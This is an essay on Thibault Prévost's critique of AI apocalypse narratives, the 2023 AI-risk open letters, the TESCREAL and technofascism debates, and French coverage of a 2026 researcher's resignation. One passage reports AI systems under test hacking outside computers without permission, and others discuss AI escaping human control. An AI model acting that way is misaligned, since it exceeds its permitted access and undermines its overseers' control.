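# Thibault Prévost's Les prophètes de l'IA and its critique of AI apocalypse narratives

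## The book and the debate it entered

*Les prophètes de l'IA* is an essay by the French journalist Thibault Prévost about the people who announce that artificial intelligence will save humanity or wipe it out. Its subtitle, *Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse*, means "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse". Lux Éditeur, a Montreal publisher, published the book in French on 3 October 2024. It has 216 pages and belongs to the series "Futur proche" (near future). According to Lux, Prévost treats the promise of salvation and the threat of extinction as one story with religious overtones, which AI companies tell investors and the press and which helps a small elite impose its power.

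The back cover of Prévost's book describes the people he calls "prophets" as engineers, researchers, philosophers, company heads, investors and billionaires. It says that most are white men, that they come from Stanford, Oxford, Harvard or MIT, and that hardly a week passes without one of them delivering an oracle in the press. It also says that others call them "doomers" or techno-oligarchs. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Not all doomers are oligarchs, or the reverse, since a professor can fear AI without owning shares in it and a billionaire can find the fear silly. Calling both groups "prophets" therefore implies a connection between them, and one way to check it is to look at the lists of who signed what in 2023.

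Prévost is a freelancer who had covered new technology for French media for about ten years when the book appeared. Terouinard (2026), in *Book club*, a column in the magazine Fisheye Immersive, traces his career from the online magazine Slate in the early 2010s to Arrêt sur images, a French media criticism site where he examines the technology industry's promises and the storytelling around them. As a media critic, he looks at a prediction first as a story that somebody tells for a reason. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), published in September 2026, he wrote about the press coverage of AI extinction as a failure of journalism. His second book for Lux, *Technologie du coup d'État* (2026), deals with the young engineers who took hold of the US federal government's data.

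Lux Éditeur describes itself on its *Foreign Rights* page as radical and independent, and as a leader among French-language publishers of that kind. *Les prophètes de l'IA*, a political essay for the general reader, fits its list, which covers social history and political thought. Lux ends its summary of the book by asking what "we" can do about an amalgam of authoritarianism and capitalism.

### The two open letters of 2023

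OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes fluent text on request, in November 2022. Within months, people who had never thought about AI were using it or arguing about it. Two public appeals followed in the spring of 2023. Journalists often treat them as one, although their organisers, their demands and some of their most important signatories were different.

The earlier appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories did not ask for a halt to all AI research. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose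 a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, marks to identify machine-made content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest passage is a question about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The signatories also wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", a point Prévost's readers might find familiar. The campaigners behind the pause and the critics of Silicon Valley were closer on who should hold power over AI than either side usually acknowledges.

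Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) names two of them, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and says the other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. The letter leaked ahead of schedule, and people maliciously added false signatures to the early list. The institute then tightened its checks. It had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the total has since reached 31,810.

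A few of the prominent signatories did run AI companies. Emad Mostaque was chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Connor Leahy headed a smaller firm, Conjecture. Elon Musk signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), reports emerged soon afterwards that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT, which lends some support to the suspicion that a pause would have suited a latecomer. But according to the same article, no executives of the major AI companies had supported the letter, though three employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it. Most of the other prominent signatories were academics, including the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Sorbonne AI researchers Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers.

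The second appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. Its organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. The statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show those who had them how many others shared them. In his New York Times report, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories.

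This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mostaque signed again, and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not. Many signatories had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, had left Google earlier that year to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the French computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

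Anyone who suspects the executives of salesmanship can point to the difference between the two texts. The pause would have delayed the leading labs' next models by at least six months, and the heads of those labs did not sign the appeal for it. The May statement committed nobody to anything, so an executive could sign it and go on training a larger model. This pattern fits executives who wanted the prestige of a dangerous product without having to slow down. It also fits executives who were afraid but unwilling to stop while their rivals carried on, which is how the Future of Life Institute read them at the time. Salesmanship does not explain why Bengio and Russell signed both texts, since the pause would have hurt the industry.

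The suspicion dates back to the letters themselves. In March 2023 Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that talk of an AI apocalypse "serves your marketing strategy" if you run a company like Altman's. After the May statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed to the Center for AI Safety's opaque funding and wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and so gained a say when legislators wrote them. Critics had already accused the Future of Life Institute of feeding the hype with its letter. Its staff replied that they assumed human-level AI was possible, and coming sooner than many had expected, because they knew of no natural law against it. They added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

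### Four terms that the debate runs together

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, for instance through a war so destructive that the survivors could never rebuild. People who take such risks seriously recommend equally large precautions. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, asked world leaders to act on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI.

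*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Some people who believe companies could build one want a legal ban. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

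*Longtermism* is the ethical position that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. A longtermist with a million dollars to give away might choose research on preventing engineered pandemics over relief for people who are poor today, because extinction would kill eight billion people and also prevent every life that could have followed. Critics worry that this reasoning can make almost any loss in the present look small beside all the generations to come. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI*, an extract from a news article on those critics, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for many years. When a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to prevent a destructive superintelligence, he answered that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population".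 He later deleted the post. One deleted post is poor evidence about a whole school of ethics, but it does illustrate the critics' concern.

In debates about AI, *accelerationism* is the view that developers should build the technology as fast as possible because the gains outweigh the dangers. An accelerationist would have advised the labs to ignore the March letter, arguing that if AI is going to find new medicines, a six-month delay means some patients will die waiting for them.

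A person can accept existential risk, superintelligence or longtermism without accepting the other two. A nuclear strategist may work on existential risk without ever considering AI. People can also worry about existential risk from AI without expecting superintelligence. In the notes to its letter, the Future of Life Institute cited a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on current and near-term AI as a possible "existential risk factor". Many accelerationists expect superintelligence and look forward to it. A longtermist may judge that AI matters less for the far future than war or the decay of political institutions. People can oppose extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone now alive. The signatories of the May statement did not appeal to future generations. They compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which are terrible for people alive today.

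Even if a critic of the prophets showed that longtermism is bad ethics and that the billionaires who like it do so for bad reasons, this would leave open whether an AI system could escape human control and do enormous harm. The answer depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can govern them.

### Marketing or a real alarm

Lux's English summary of Prévost's book opens with a very compressed account of 2023. In it, the people who had developed ChatGPT and other generative AI, and had grown richer from it, announced that their product could wipe everyone out and called for a moratorium on research. Mostaque fits this description well, since he ran a generative AI company and signed both texts. Altman, whose company made ChatGPT, fits only half of it, because he signed the extinction statement, which did not call for a moratorium. The call for a pause came from a think tank and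 academics outside the large companies, and it covered the training of the most powerful systems, not research as a whole.

Lux then asks, "Extreme marketing or a real threat to humanity?" Both can be true, because a company can profit from an accurate warning, but Lux favours the marketing explanation. The publisher calls the techno-oligarchs "child kings who have been allowed to seize power" and says they now play the messiah to keep the public in shock and awe and to hold on to their control of the tool. Lux says the tool, contrary to their claims, "cannot bring about the end of time", but it does see a real danger to "civil society and our freedoms".

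## The argument that apocalypse and salvation serve the same interests

Lux's verdict on AI rests on Prévost's longer argument about the people who make it. That argument, which Lux outlines on the back cover and in its English summary, consists of five main claims. Other critics of the industry have reached similar views, and their work fills in some of the reasoning.

1. A small and socially similar group announces both the rescue and the ruin. On the back cover of Prévost's book, Lux places the prophets in the university and business elites and calls them a "congregation". They describe an AI so intelligent that it could either save humanity or annihilate it, and sometimes one person speaks of both: Altman promises great benefits from his company's products and signed the extinction statement of 2023. A newspaper reader who meets an optimist on Monday and a pessimist on Thursday may think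 she has heard the whole range of opinion. If both come from the same few universities and firms, she has heard from one milieu, and perhaps never from a warehouse worker whose employer already uses AI to set the shifts. A shared background does not make a forecast false, but ten prophets who agree count for less than ten witnesses who have never met.

2. Their talk has a religious form. Lux writes that Silicon Valley has long been fertile ground for eccentric spiritualities, and that the industry has stopped selling progress and now sells "la métamorphose" and "la fin de l'histoire" (metamorphosis and the end of history). Progress comes in steps, and voters can ask what each one costs. A metamorphosis happens once. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces a similar dream to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil: the body is imperfect and bound to die, and technology will free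 the mind from it. Schwarz (2025), in *Conjuring the End*, describes a story of doom and renewal among technology elites and points to a Financial Times article in which the investor Peter Thiel praised *apokálypsis*, the Greek word for an unveiling. In the Christian Apocalypse the old world perishes and the faithful receive a new one, so doom and salvation belong to a single story. In the Silicon Valley version, the builders of the machine are the chosen few.

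3. Claiming such power for a product attracts money and attention and makes its makers seem indispensable. According to Lux, AI start-ups now sell investors the imminence of the end times. An investor who sees a one-in-a-hundred chance that a company will own a machine worth ten trillion dollars can justify valuing the company at a hundred billion, even if it has never made a profit. A warning can raise that estimate as well as a promise can, since a machine able to kill everyone must be very powerful. Governments will then want advice from people who understand the machine, and many of those people work for its makers. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a related effect of promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The promise makes the industry's present course look inevitable, and essential to American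 prosperity and dominance. A town council that objects to a data centre then seems to be standing in the way of history.

4. The technology cannot end the world. Lux asserts this in its English summary of Prévost's book and gives no technical reason. The best case for it draws on the points about money and religion. People with a financial interest in a frightening forecast are making it, and it resembles many earlier prophecies of the end, all of which failed. A careful reader should therefore want better evidence than a prophet's word. But this is only a reason to set the prophets' testimony aside, and the danger may be real without it.

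5. The real danger is the authoritarian and economic power that the story helps its tellers gain. The prophets, Lux writes, want people to believe in their omnipotence "pour mieux imposer leur pouvoir" (the better to impose their power). A public that thinks a company is building a god may tolerate things from it that it would never accept from a maker of office software. The book came out a month before Donald Trump won re-election, and Schwarz observes that the American technology elite has since embraced its power in the open. Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, examines the convergence between that elite and the Trump administration. "Technofascism" is his word for what is emerging from this alliance of technology magnates and authoritarian politics.

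The claim about power has the most support of the five, and it does not depend on AI being harmless. A company could gain power over a government and also lose control of its own AI. It is harder to tell how much talk of apocalypse contributed to the companies' power. Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, opens an interview with the philosopher Émile Torres by recalling that a handful of firms built a surveillance apparatus out of people's data. They had done much of that before ChatGPT existed, through free email and targeted advertising, without needing prophecies about AI.

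### Why Prévost can treat opposite advice as one ideology

Longtermists who warn about AI and accelerationists who urge speed give governments opposite advice. On the back cover, the publisher, Lux, names neither camp but mentions both apocalypse and salvation in one sentence about a machine so intelligent that it becomes divine, which explains how the two camps can belong together.

People who predict apocalypse and people who predict salvation both expect AI of almost unlimited power, and many on each side expect it soon. Both think humanity's fate depends on what a few laboratories do. They also weigh present harms against the interests of huge numbers of people, such as all future generations or all the patients faster AI development might cure. An illustrator's loss of income to an image generator seems negligible by comparison. On this reading, the two camps disagree about whether such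 an AI would be harmful or beneficial, and their debate leaves out anyone who doubts that it will exist.

This argument holds only if both camps take their shared premise on faith. Two engineers can agree that a dam holds back a lot of water and disagree about whether it will burst. Nobody would say they share an ideology, because anyone can measure the water. If AI systems could become as powerful as both camps expect, their agreement would be no more suspicious than the engineers'. Prévost's claim that the camps share one ideology therefore depends on the technology being unable to do what the prophets fear, which is the claim for which Lux offers the least support.

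### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He published a long account of his beliefs on his Substack newsletter on 16 October 2023, less than five months after the extinction statement. He fits Lux's description of a prophet well because he is a billionaire investor who predicts the future of humanity, although he studied at the University of Illinois, not at one of the four universities on the back cover.

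Andreessen (2023) wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* almost as a creed, beginning one short paragraph after another with "We believe". He calls AI a philosopher's stone and ends with a list of "patron saints". In Fortune, Jones (2023) highlighted his belief that the world's population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more" and then grow far beyond that as humans settle other planets. She also quoted his boast that people no longer cower before the lightning bolt: "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." Max Olson, a reader who shared the manifesto because it matched his own beliefs, wondered whether this ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status". His remark supports Prévost more than a hostile critic's would, because he did not mean it as criticism.

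Andreessen denied that he was a utopian and said techno-optimism was not a political philosophy. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejected both denials. The politics are easiest to see in Andreessen's argument that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Anyone who accepts this will find regulation hard to justify, because even a cautious safety test would count as killing patients. Longtermists can use the same reasoning to argue against haste, and they would recognise Andreessen's vision of billions of future people and settled planets.

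Other passages fit Prévost's account badly. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies, alongside sustainability and tech ethics. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had already compared the movement against AI risk to an apocalyptic cult and accused some of its allies of wanting regulation that would shield them from competitors. A leading accelerationist had therefore made both the religious and the financial accusation against people who warn about AI more than a year before the book appeared. Prévost could cite this as an insider's support for his critique. It also shows how easily anyone can make an accusation of self-interest, since almost everybody with a strong opinion about AI has money, status or a career at stake.

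Andreessen sells salvation rather than apocalypse, so the book's subtitle covers him only if both stories serve the same interests for the people who tell them. That may well be true for investors, but a government would hear the apocalypse story as a demand for supervision and the salvation story as a demand to be left alone.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known attempt to group those who warn about AI with those who are enthusiastic about it came from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics. When the publisher Zuade Kaufman introduced them at Truthdig's live discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled that they coined the acronym TESCREAL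 while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics for the American magazine.

The letters in TESCREAL stand for seven movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* page lists as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and the extropians were an early organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect machines to begin improving themselves so fast that history departs radically from its ordinary course. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. The rationalists are a largely online community who try to reason better and have discussed the dangers of AI for many years. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out where money or effort will do the most good, and some became longtermists when they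 began to include future people in that calculation.

In a 2024 First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build AGI. They answer that the values behind much of the effort descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and transhumanists hope to improve it by engineering. One link between the two movements is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and also led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices of race, class, sex and disability remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They write that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability.

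Tracing the ancestry of an idea can suggest where to look for a prejudice, but it cannot show that the prejudice is still there. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and statisticians still use the correlation coefficient. The ideologies grouped under the acronym TESCREAL are also only loosely connected. Someone may give a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity because effective altruists persuaded her, and have no wish to live on Mars or inside a computer. Accelerationism is not part of the acronym, though Andreessen shares the cosmists' hope of settling other planets.

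Prévost's case closely resembles the TESCREAL thesis. The people are mostly the same, and so is the conclusion that grand talk about humanity helps a few of them gather power. Neither of Lux's descriptions of the book mentions Gebru, Torres, the acronym or eugenics, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Prévost relies on them. Lux explains the talk by comparing the prophets to a religious congregation, while Gebru and Torres trace a line of descent from one movement to the next. Their account depends more on the prophets meaning what they say.

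### Salesmen or believers

Executives could have signed the 2023 warnings about AI out of cynicism or fear, and their signatures are equally consistent with both. They promote the apocalypse narrative in either case, but it is a marketing campaign only if they are cynical.

Lux favors the marketing explanation. It writes that start-ups "sell" the end of time and that the prophets "want to make us believe" in their omnipotence for a purpose. In its English summary, it describes them as "playing messiah", which implies that they know they are pretending. But Lux also calls them a congregation, and Silicon Valley is full of eccentric spiritualities, so they may believe what they preach. In the summary of his September 2026 column on the press, Prévost writes only that the media panic delighted the industry, which could be true even if no one in the industry had planned it.

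To show that the prophets do not believe their own forecasts, Prévost would need something like a memo or a private remark in which one of them admits it. Lux cites nothing of the kind. There is better evidence that they are sincere. Moravec published *Mind Children*, his book about minds moving into machines, in 1988, and Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, long before anyone was selling chatbots. DAIR's page on *The TESCREAL Bundle* attributes the drive to build AGI to an ideology, which can only motivate people who hold it. Sincere belief that happens to be profitable is therefore the better-supported reading of the movement as a whole. It may be wrong about particular executives, especially those who began predicting the end of the world after 2022.

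Prévost's argument doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose ten founders each give an honest forecast of what their AI will do, and investors put most of their money into the company with the grandest one. Five years later, its founder runs the largest of the ten companies and newspapers quote her every week. The public hears mostly the grandest forecast, even though nobody has lied. Journalists can embarrass a cynic into silence by exposing his motives, but a believer will carry on, and may take larger risks than the cynic would because she thinks so much depends on her building the technology first.

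### What Prévost proposes

If the danger is the power of a few companies and their owners, better engineering will not remove it. An AI system that obeyed its makers perfectly would make them even more powerful. Prévost therefore looks for a political remedy. Lux only asks what anyone can do, but Prévost (2026) gives a partial answer in *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* ("Everybody hates the algorithm"), a column for Arrêt sur images published almost two years after the book. In its opening summary, he welcomes the movement against AI, data centres and what he calls Silicon Valley's deadly project. He writes that the movement has at last become mainstream, first in the global South and now in the West. He wants the French left to take up the criticism of technology before the presidential election due in spring 2027.

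That gives activists and left-wing candidates something to do, but it does not specify which law a government should pass, and it does not address voters on the right who dislike the power of technology companies. Gebru and Torres make a more specific request of researchers, asking them to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols and to stop trying to build a machine that is supposed to know everything. A hospital can test a program that looks for tumours in X-rays against thousands of patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. Nobody can write an equivalent test for a system meant to do any job. Campaigners for a pause in 2023 used a similar argument when they asked the labs to stop until outside experts had agreed on safety rules. A government could adopt such a rule without deciding whether the prophets believe their predictions or use them to sell products.

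## How the book was received in France and how its argument returned in 2026

Hubert Guillaud, a French journalist who writes about the effects of automated systems on public life, reviewed *Les prophètes de l'IA* for the site Dans les algorithmes on 8 November 2024, five weeks after the book came out and three days after Trump won re-election. In March 2025 Framablog, the blog of the French free-software association Framasoft, republished the review under a title about an alternative to technofascism. Lux Éditeur had not used the word fascism in its English summary of the book. Between the two publications, Trump had taken office and the young engineers described in Prévost's second book had gained access to the federal government's data, so it was easy by then to read his book on AI prophecies as being about the people running Washington.

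The rest of the French-language press seems to have given the book little space, and no hostile review became well known. That is weak evidence that Prévost convinced anyone, because a small radical publisher's readers mostly agree with it already, and the executives and investors he criticises work in English. The Swiss library catalogue RERO lists the book under two subject headings, artificial intelligence and the end of the world.

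### *Apocalypse Nerds* and the turn to state power

A year after Prévost's book, two other French journalists, Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, published *Apocalypse Nerds*, a book on the politics of the technology elite. Its subtitle means "how the techno-fascists took power". Hadjadji specialises in the political economy of digital technology, and Tesquet is an investigative reporter at the magazine Télérama. According to a podcast description on the platform Ausha, Éditions Divergences published the book in September 2025.

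While Prévost starts from predictions about AI, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026), in *L'avenir du technofascisme*, a long interview about their book, start from what a group of entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues want to do with the state. They describe a strategy of fragmentation, whose supporters first weaken federations such as the European Union in the name of the nation, then make nations compete with private entities that offer the same services, including security. A government would have to compete with investor-owned towns for residents, as mobile phone companies compete for customers. Hadjadji connects this plan to the American intervention in Venezuela in January 2026 and to the possible annexation of Greenland, where the same people could obtain minerals, sites for data centres and land for "Freedom Cities" outside ordinary law.

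AI has a smaller and more practical role in this story than in Prévost's. OpenAgenda's *Discussion autour du livre “Apocalypse nerds”*, an announcement for a public event with the two journalists, says that techno-fascists would strip the state of its substance and replace it with algorithms and chatbots. A private company's program could, for example, replace the official who decides whether a family may stay in the country. If a government were willing to use the program, this could happen even if it were not superintelligent or even very good.

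The apocalypse of the title comes partly from the film *Apocalypse Now* and partly from Peter Thiel's fondness for the Bible. Hadjadji and Tesquet differ a little over how seriously to take the apocalyptic talk. Tesquet thinks the fear is real. He says these men often confuse the end of civilisation with their own end, and are both jubilant about their political success and frightened of the present. Hadjadji calls her reading more Marxist. "Comme souvent, l'idéologie sert de voile", she says (as often, ideology serves as a veil), and she thinks Thiel's religious language draws attention away from his investments, above all Palantir, a surveillance company that now works for almost every level of the American government.

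Hadjadji and her co-author are repeating the old disagreement about salesmen and believers. Hadjadji's version has the advantage that journalists can check much of it, since governments publish contracts and companies publish accounts. But she overstates it when she says that defence is now the leading source of growth for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That is hard to believe, because these companies make most of their money from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing.

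One of the interviewers, Jean-Louis Missika, objected that Thiel and Andreessen are in a minority in Silicon Valley. Most of the other executives had come to support Trump for practical reasons, he said, and would adapt again if the Democrats won the midterm elections. Tesquet partly agreed, saying that some American nationalists, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, distrust the technology elite for that reason. They see Thiel as a committed ally, he said, but consider the loyalty of Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg a gesture. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether "the prophets" as a group believe what they say, since Thiel may and Zuckerberg may not. A critic would have to make the case against each of them separately.

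*Apocalypse Nerds* shares the strongest point of Prévost's book, its critique of the power of a few companies, and avoids the weakest, the assertion that AI cannot end the world. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years could accept everything in it about Palantir. But the overlap does not show that one book grew out of the other. Hadjadji says that many people had worked on the subject before she and her co-author did. She singles out Sylvie Laurent's *La Contre-révolution californienne*, a short book on the technology industry's ties to reactionary thinkers, including eugenicists. Her own research began with an essay on cryptocurrency. She approached the subject through the history of the American right, which did not require Prévost's work on predictions about AI.

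### What French critics mean by technofascism

The word on Framablog's version of Guillaud's review has no settled definition. According to OpenAgenda, Hadjadji and Tesquet use it for a set of techniques of government, not a single doctrine. This lets them group people who agree on little. In their interview, they say that hostility to democratic institutions and international law unites the movement, since its members share no principles. The drawback is that a democratic government can use the same techniques. A left-wing minister who buys software to look for benefit fraud has handed a public decision to a private algorithm, but few people would call her a fascist. The definition therefore has to include purpose as well as method, though purpose is harder to prove.

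*La sommation technologique* (Regnauld, 2026) has a chapter of more than sixty pages on technofascism "à la française", with the word "technofascism" itself in quotation marks. The book opens with the historian Robert Paxton's comparison of fascist regimes to a glue made from a resin and a hardener. The fascists supply the energy, the conservatives supply the established order, and a shared hatred of liberalism bonds them. The comparison suits an alliance between investors who want to abolish the nation state and nationalists who want to restore it. It also suggests that the two sides may split over the nation state once their common enemy has gone.

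In Quebec, Durand Folco drew his account of technofascism from two chapters of his book *Fascisme tranquille* (2025), which he calls both theoretical and militant. He says his interpretation is based on documents, without fieldwork or empirical inquiry. This is a fair way to trace where an ideology came from, but it cannot measure how many people in the industry hold it.

The artist Grégory Chatonsky thinks "technofascism" is the wrong word and proposes "vectofascism" instead. His *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme* contrasts historical fascism, which showed everybody the same images, such as the Nuremberg rallies or the giant portraits of Mussolini, with X, where a program gives each user a personal stream of posts calculated to provoke as much emotion as possible. The new name is unlikely to catch on, but his objection has practical consequences, because two neighbours who use X may have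 no propaganda in common to argue about, whereas opponents of Mussolini could point at the portrait.

### The resignation that brought extinction back into the news

In September 2026 the French media returned to the subject Prévost had started with, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic and the AI industry. *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) dispatch published in Quebec by Noovo Info, reported his departure. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he had thought more careful. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives in a race towards a self-improving superintelligence.

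Coxon also answered the accusation in Prévost's subtitle, though he may not have known of it. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He personally estimated the risk at more than 10 percent within the decade, and added that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superhuman AI obey its makers. He considered the risk from current models low.

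Anthropic was then preparing a very large stock market flotation, after a summer in which AI systems under test at several laboratories had hacked into outside computers without permission. An employee's statement that the company has no plan seems unlikely to be part of the sales pitch. Coxon gave up a career in one of the world's best-paid industries to speak out. Neither fact shows that his forecast is right, but a company using his warnings as marketing would normally have kept him on staff.

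Other facts in AFP's dispatch, carried by Noovo Info, make the companies harder to judge than Coxon. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to suspend development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that pausing alone would leave AI development to less cautious rivals. In late July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined more than a thousand people in the industry who asked Washington to prepare a way of slowing AI down. In August OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks. This was a small sacrifice, but the statement that the heads of the laboratories signed in 2023 had required none. An account of the industry based on the letters of 2023 has to consider that difference.

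On 9 September, between 10.45 and 13.30 Paris time, the story appeared on Planet.fr, Clubic, Noovo Info and the French site of Euronews. Euronews' *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026) came out in twelve other languages, from Portuguese to Persian. In *Anthropic : un chercheur démissionne*, published on the French technology site Clubic, Rochefort (2026) called Hubinger's predictions "extremely worrying". In the text it prepared for social media, Clubic wrote that some employees were convinced that AI models would soon be able to eliminate humanity, and added emojis of a robot and a warning sign.

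*Intelligence artificielle : elle pourrait détruire l'Humanité d'ici 10 ans* (Chauvin, 2026), on the general-interest site Planet.fr, reported that Coxon, the researcher who had resigned, said AI could destroy humanity within ten years. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Chauvin may have confused his prediction with Hubinger's estimate, which AFP gave as a risk "dans la décennie", a phrase that can mean either "within ten years" or "by the end of the decade".

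A second researcher, Bilal Chughtai, who had worked at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he too was extremely worried and that time might be running out. The programmers' site Developpez.com reported his comments in *Un chercheur en IA Google démissionne et met en garde*.

### Prévost and other critics answer

Prévost responded in mid-September with a column for Arrêt sur images whose subtitle means "anatomy of a journalistic failure". His summary lists what he saw as the ingredients of a week of media panic: hacking by a "civilisation" of machines, the apocalyptic prophecy of a "whistleblower" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and probabilities of extinction. Both pairs of quotation marks are his, and he has a point about the second, because a whistleblower usually reveals something an employer has hidden, such as a falsified safety test. But AFP mainly reported Coxon's judgement of the two companies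 and the words his colleagues used for the race, "crunchtime" and "endgame".

The coverage also supports Prévost's critique regardless of anyone's motives. All the experts AFP quoted in the Noovo Info version worked for an AI laboratory or had just left one: Coxon, Hubinger and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for extreme caution a few days before. The dispatch quotes no university computer scientist to confirm Hubinger's 10 percent or call it a guess, though an editor could easily have reached one. Readers learned about the danger of AI only from people the industry had trained or employed, which is very close to what Prévost had been complaining about since 2024.

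His summary goes further and says that the panic delighted the industry. AFP had asked both companies for comment, but neither had replied when the dispatch went out. They might have been pleased if investors saw the risk of extinction as a sign of power, or alarmed if legislators saw it as a reason to stop them. That month, no federal law governed the models and the Trump administration preferred light regulation, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just introduced a bill to suspend development until the country had a regulator.

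On 1 October Clément Pouré took up the argument in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in NVO, a magazine of the CGT trade union. Its title presents it as an explanation of why AI will not kill everyone within ten years and why technology bosses want to frighten people. In the introduction, Pouré writes that they do so because the belief in a deadly AI lets them steer democratic debate and influence regulation. He also writes that research has "tirelessly refuted" this belief. His point about the bosses does not depend on that claim, which goes further than the evidence allows. Researchers can show that a particular system fails at a particular task, but they cannot test machines that nobody has built. They also disagree with one another, as the signatures of Hinton and Bengio on the 2023 extinction statement show.

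A day later, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) published *La véritable I.A.pocalypse*, an opinion piece about the danger AI poses to democracy, in Synth, a French site about the politics of technology. Its title ends with "our souls served on a platter". They call this danger the *real* AI apocalypse, keeping the prophets' word but changing what it refers to. Lux had also done this in its summary of Prévost's book. Calling one danger "real" suggests that the other is not, though the two do not exclude each other.

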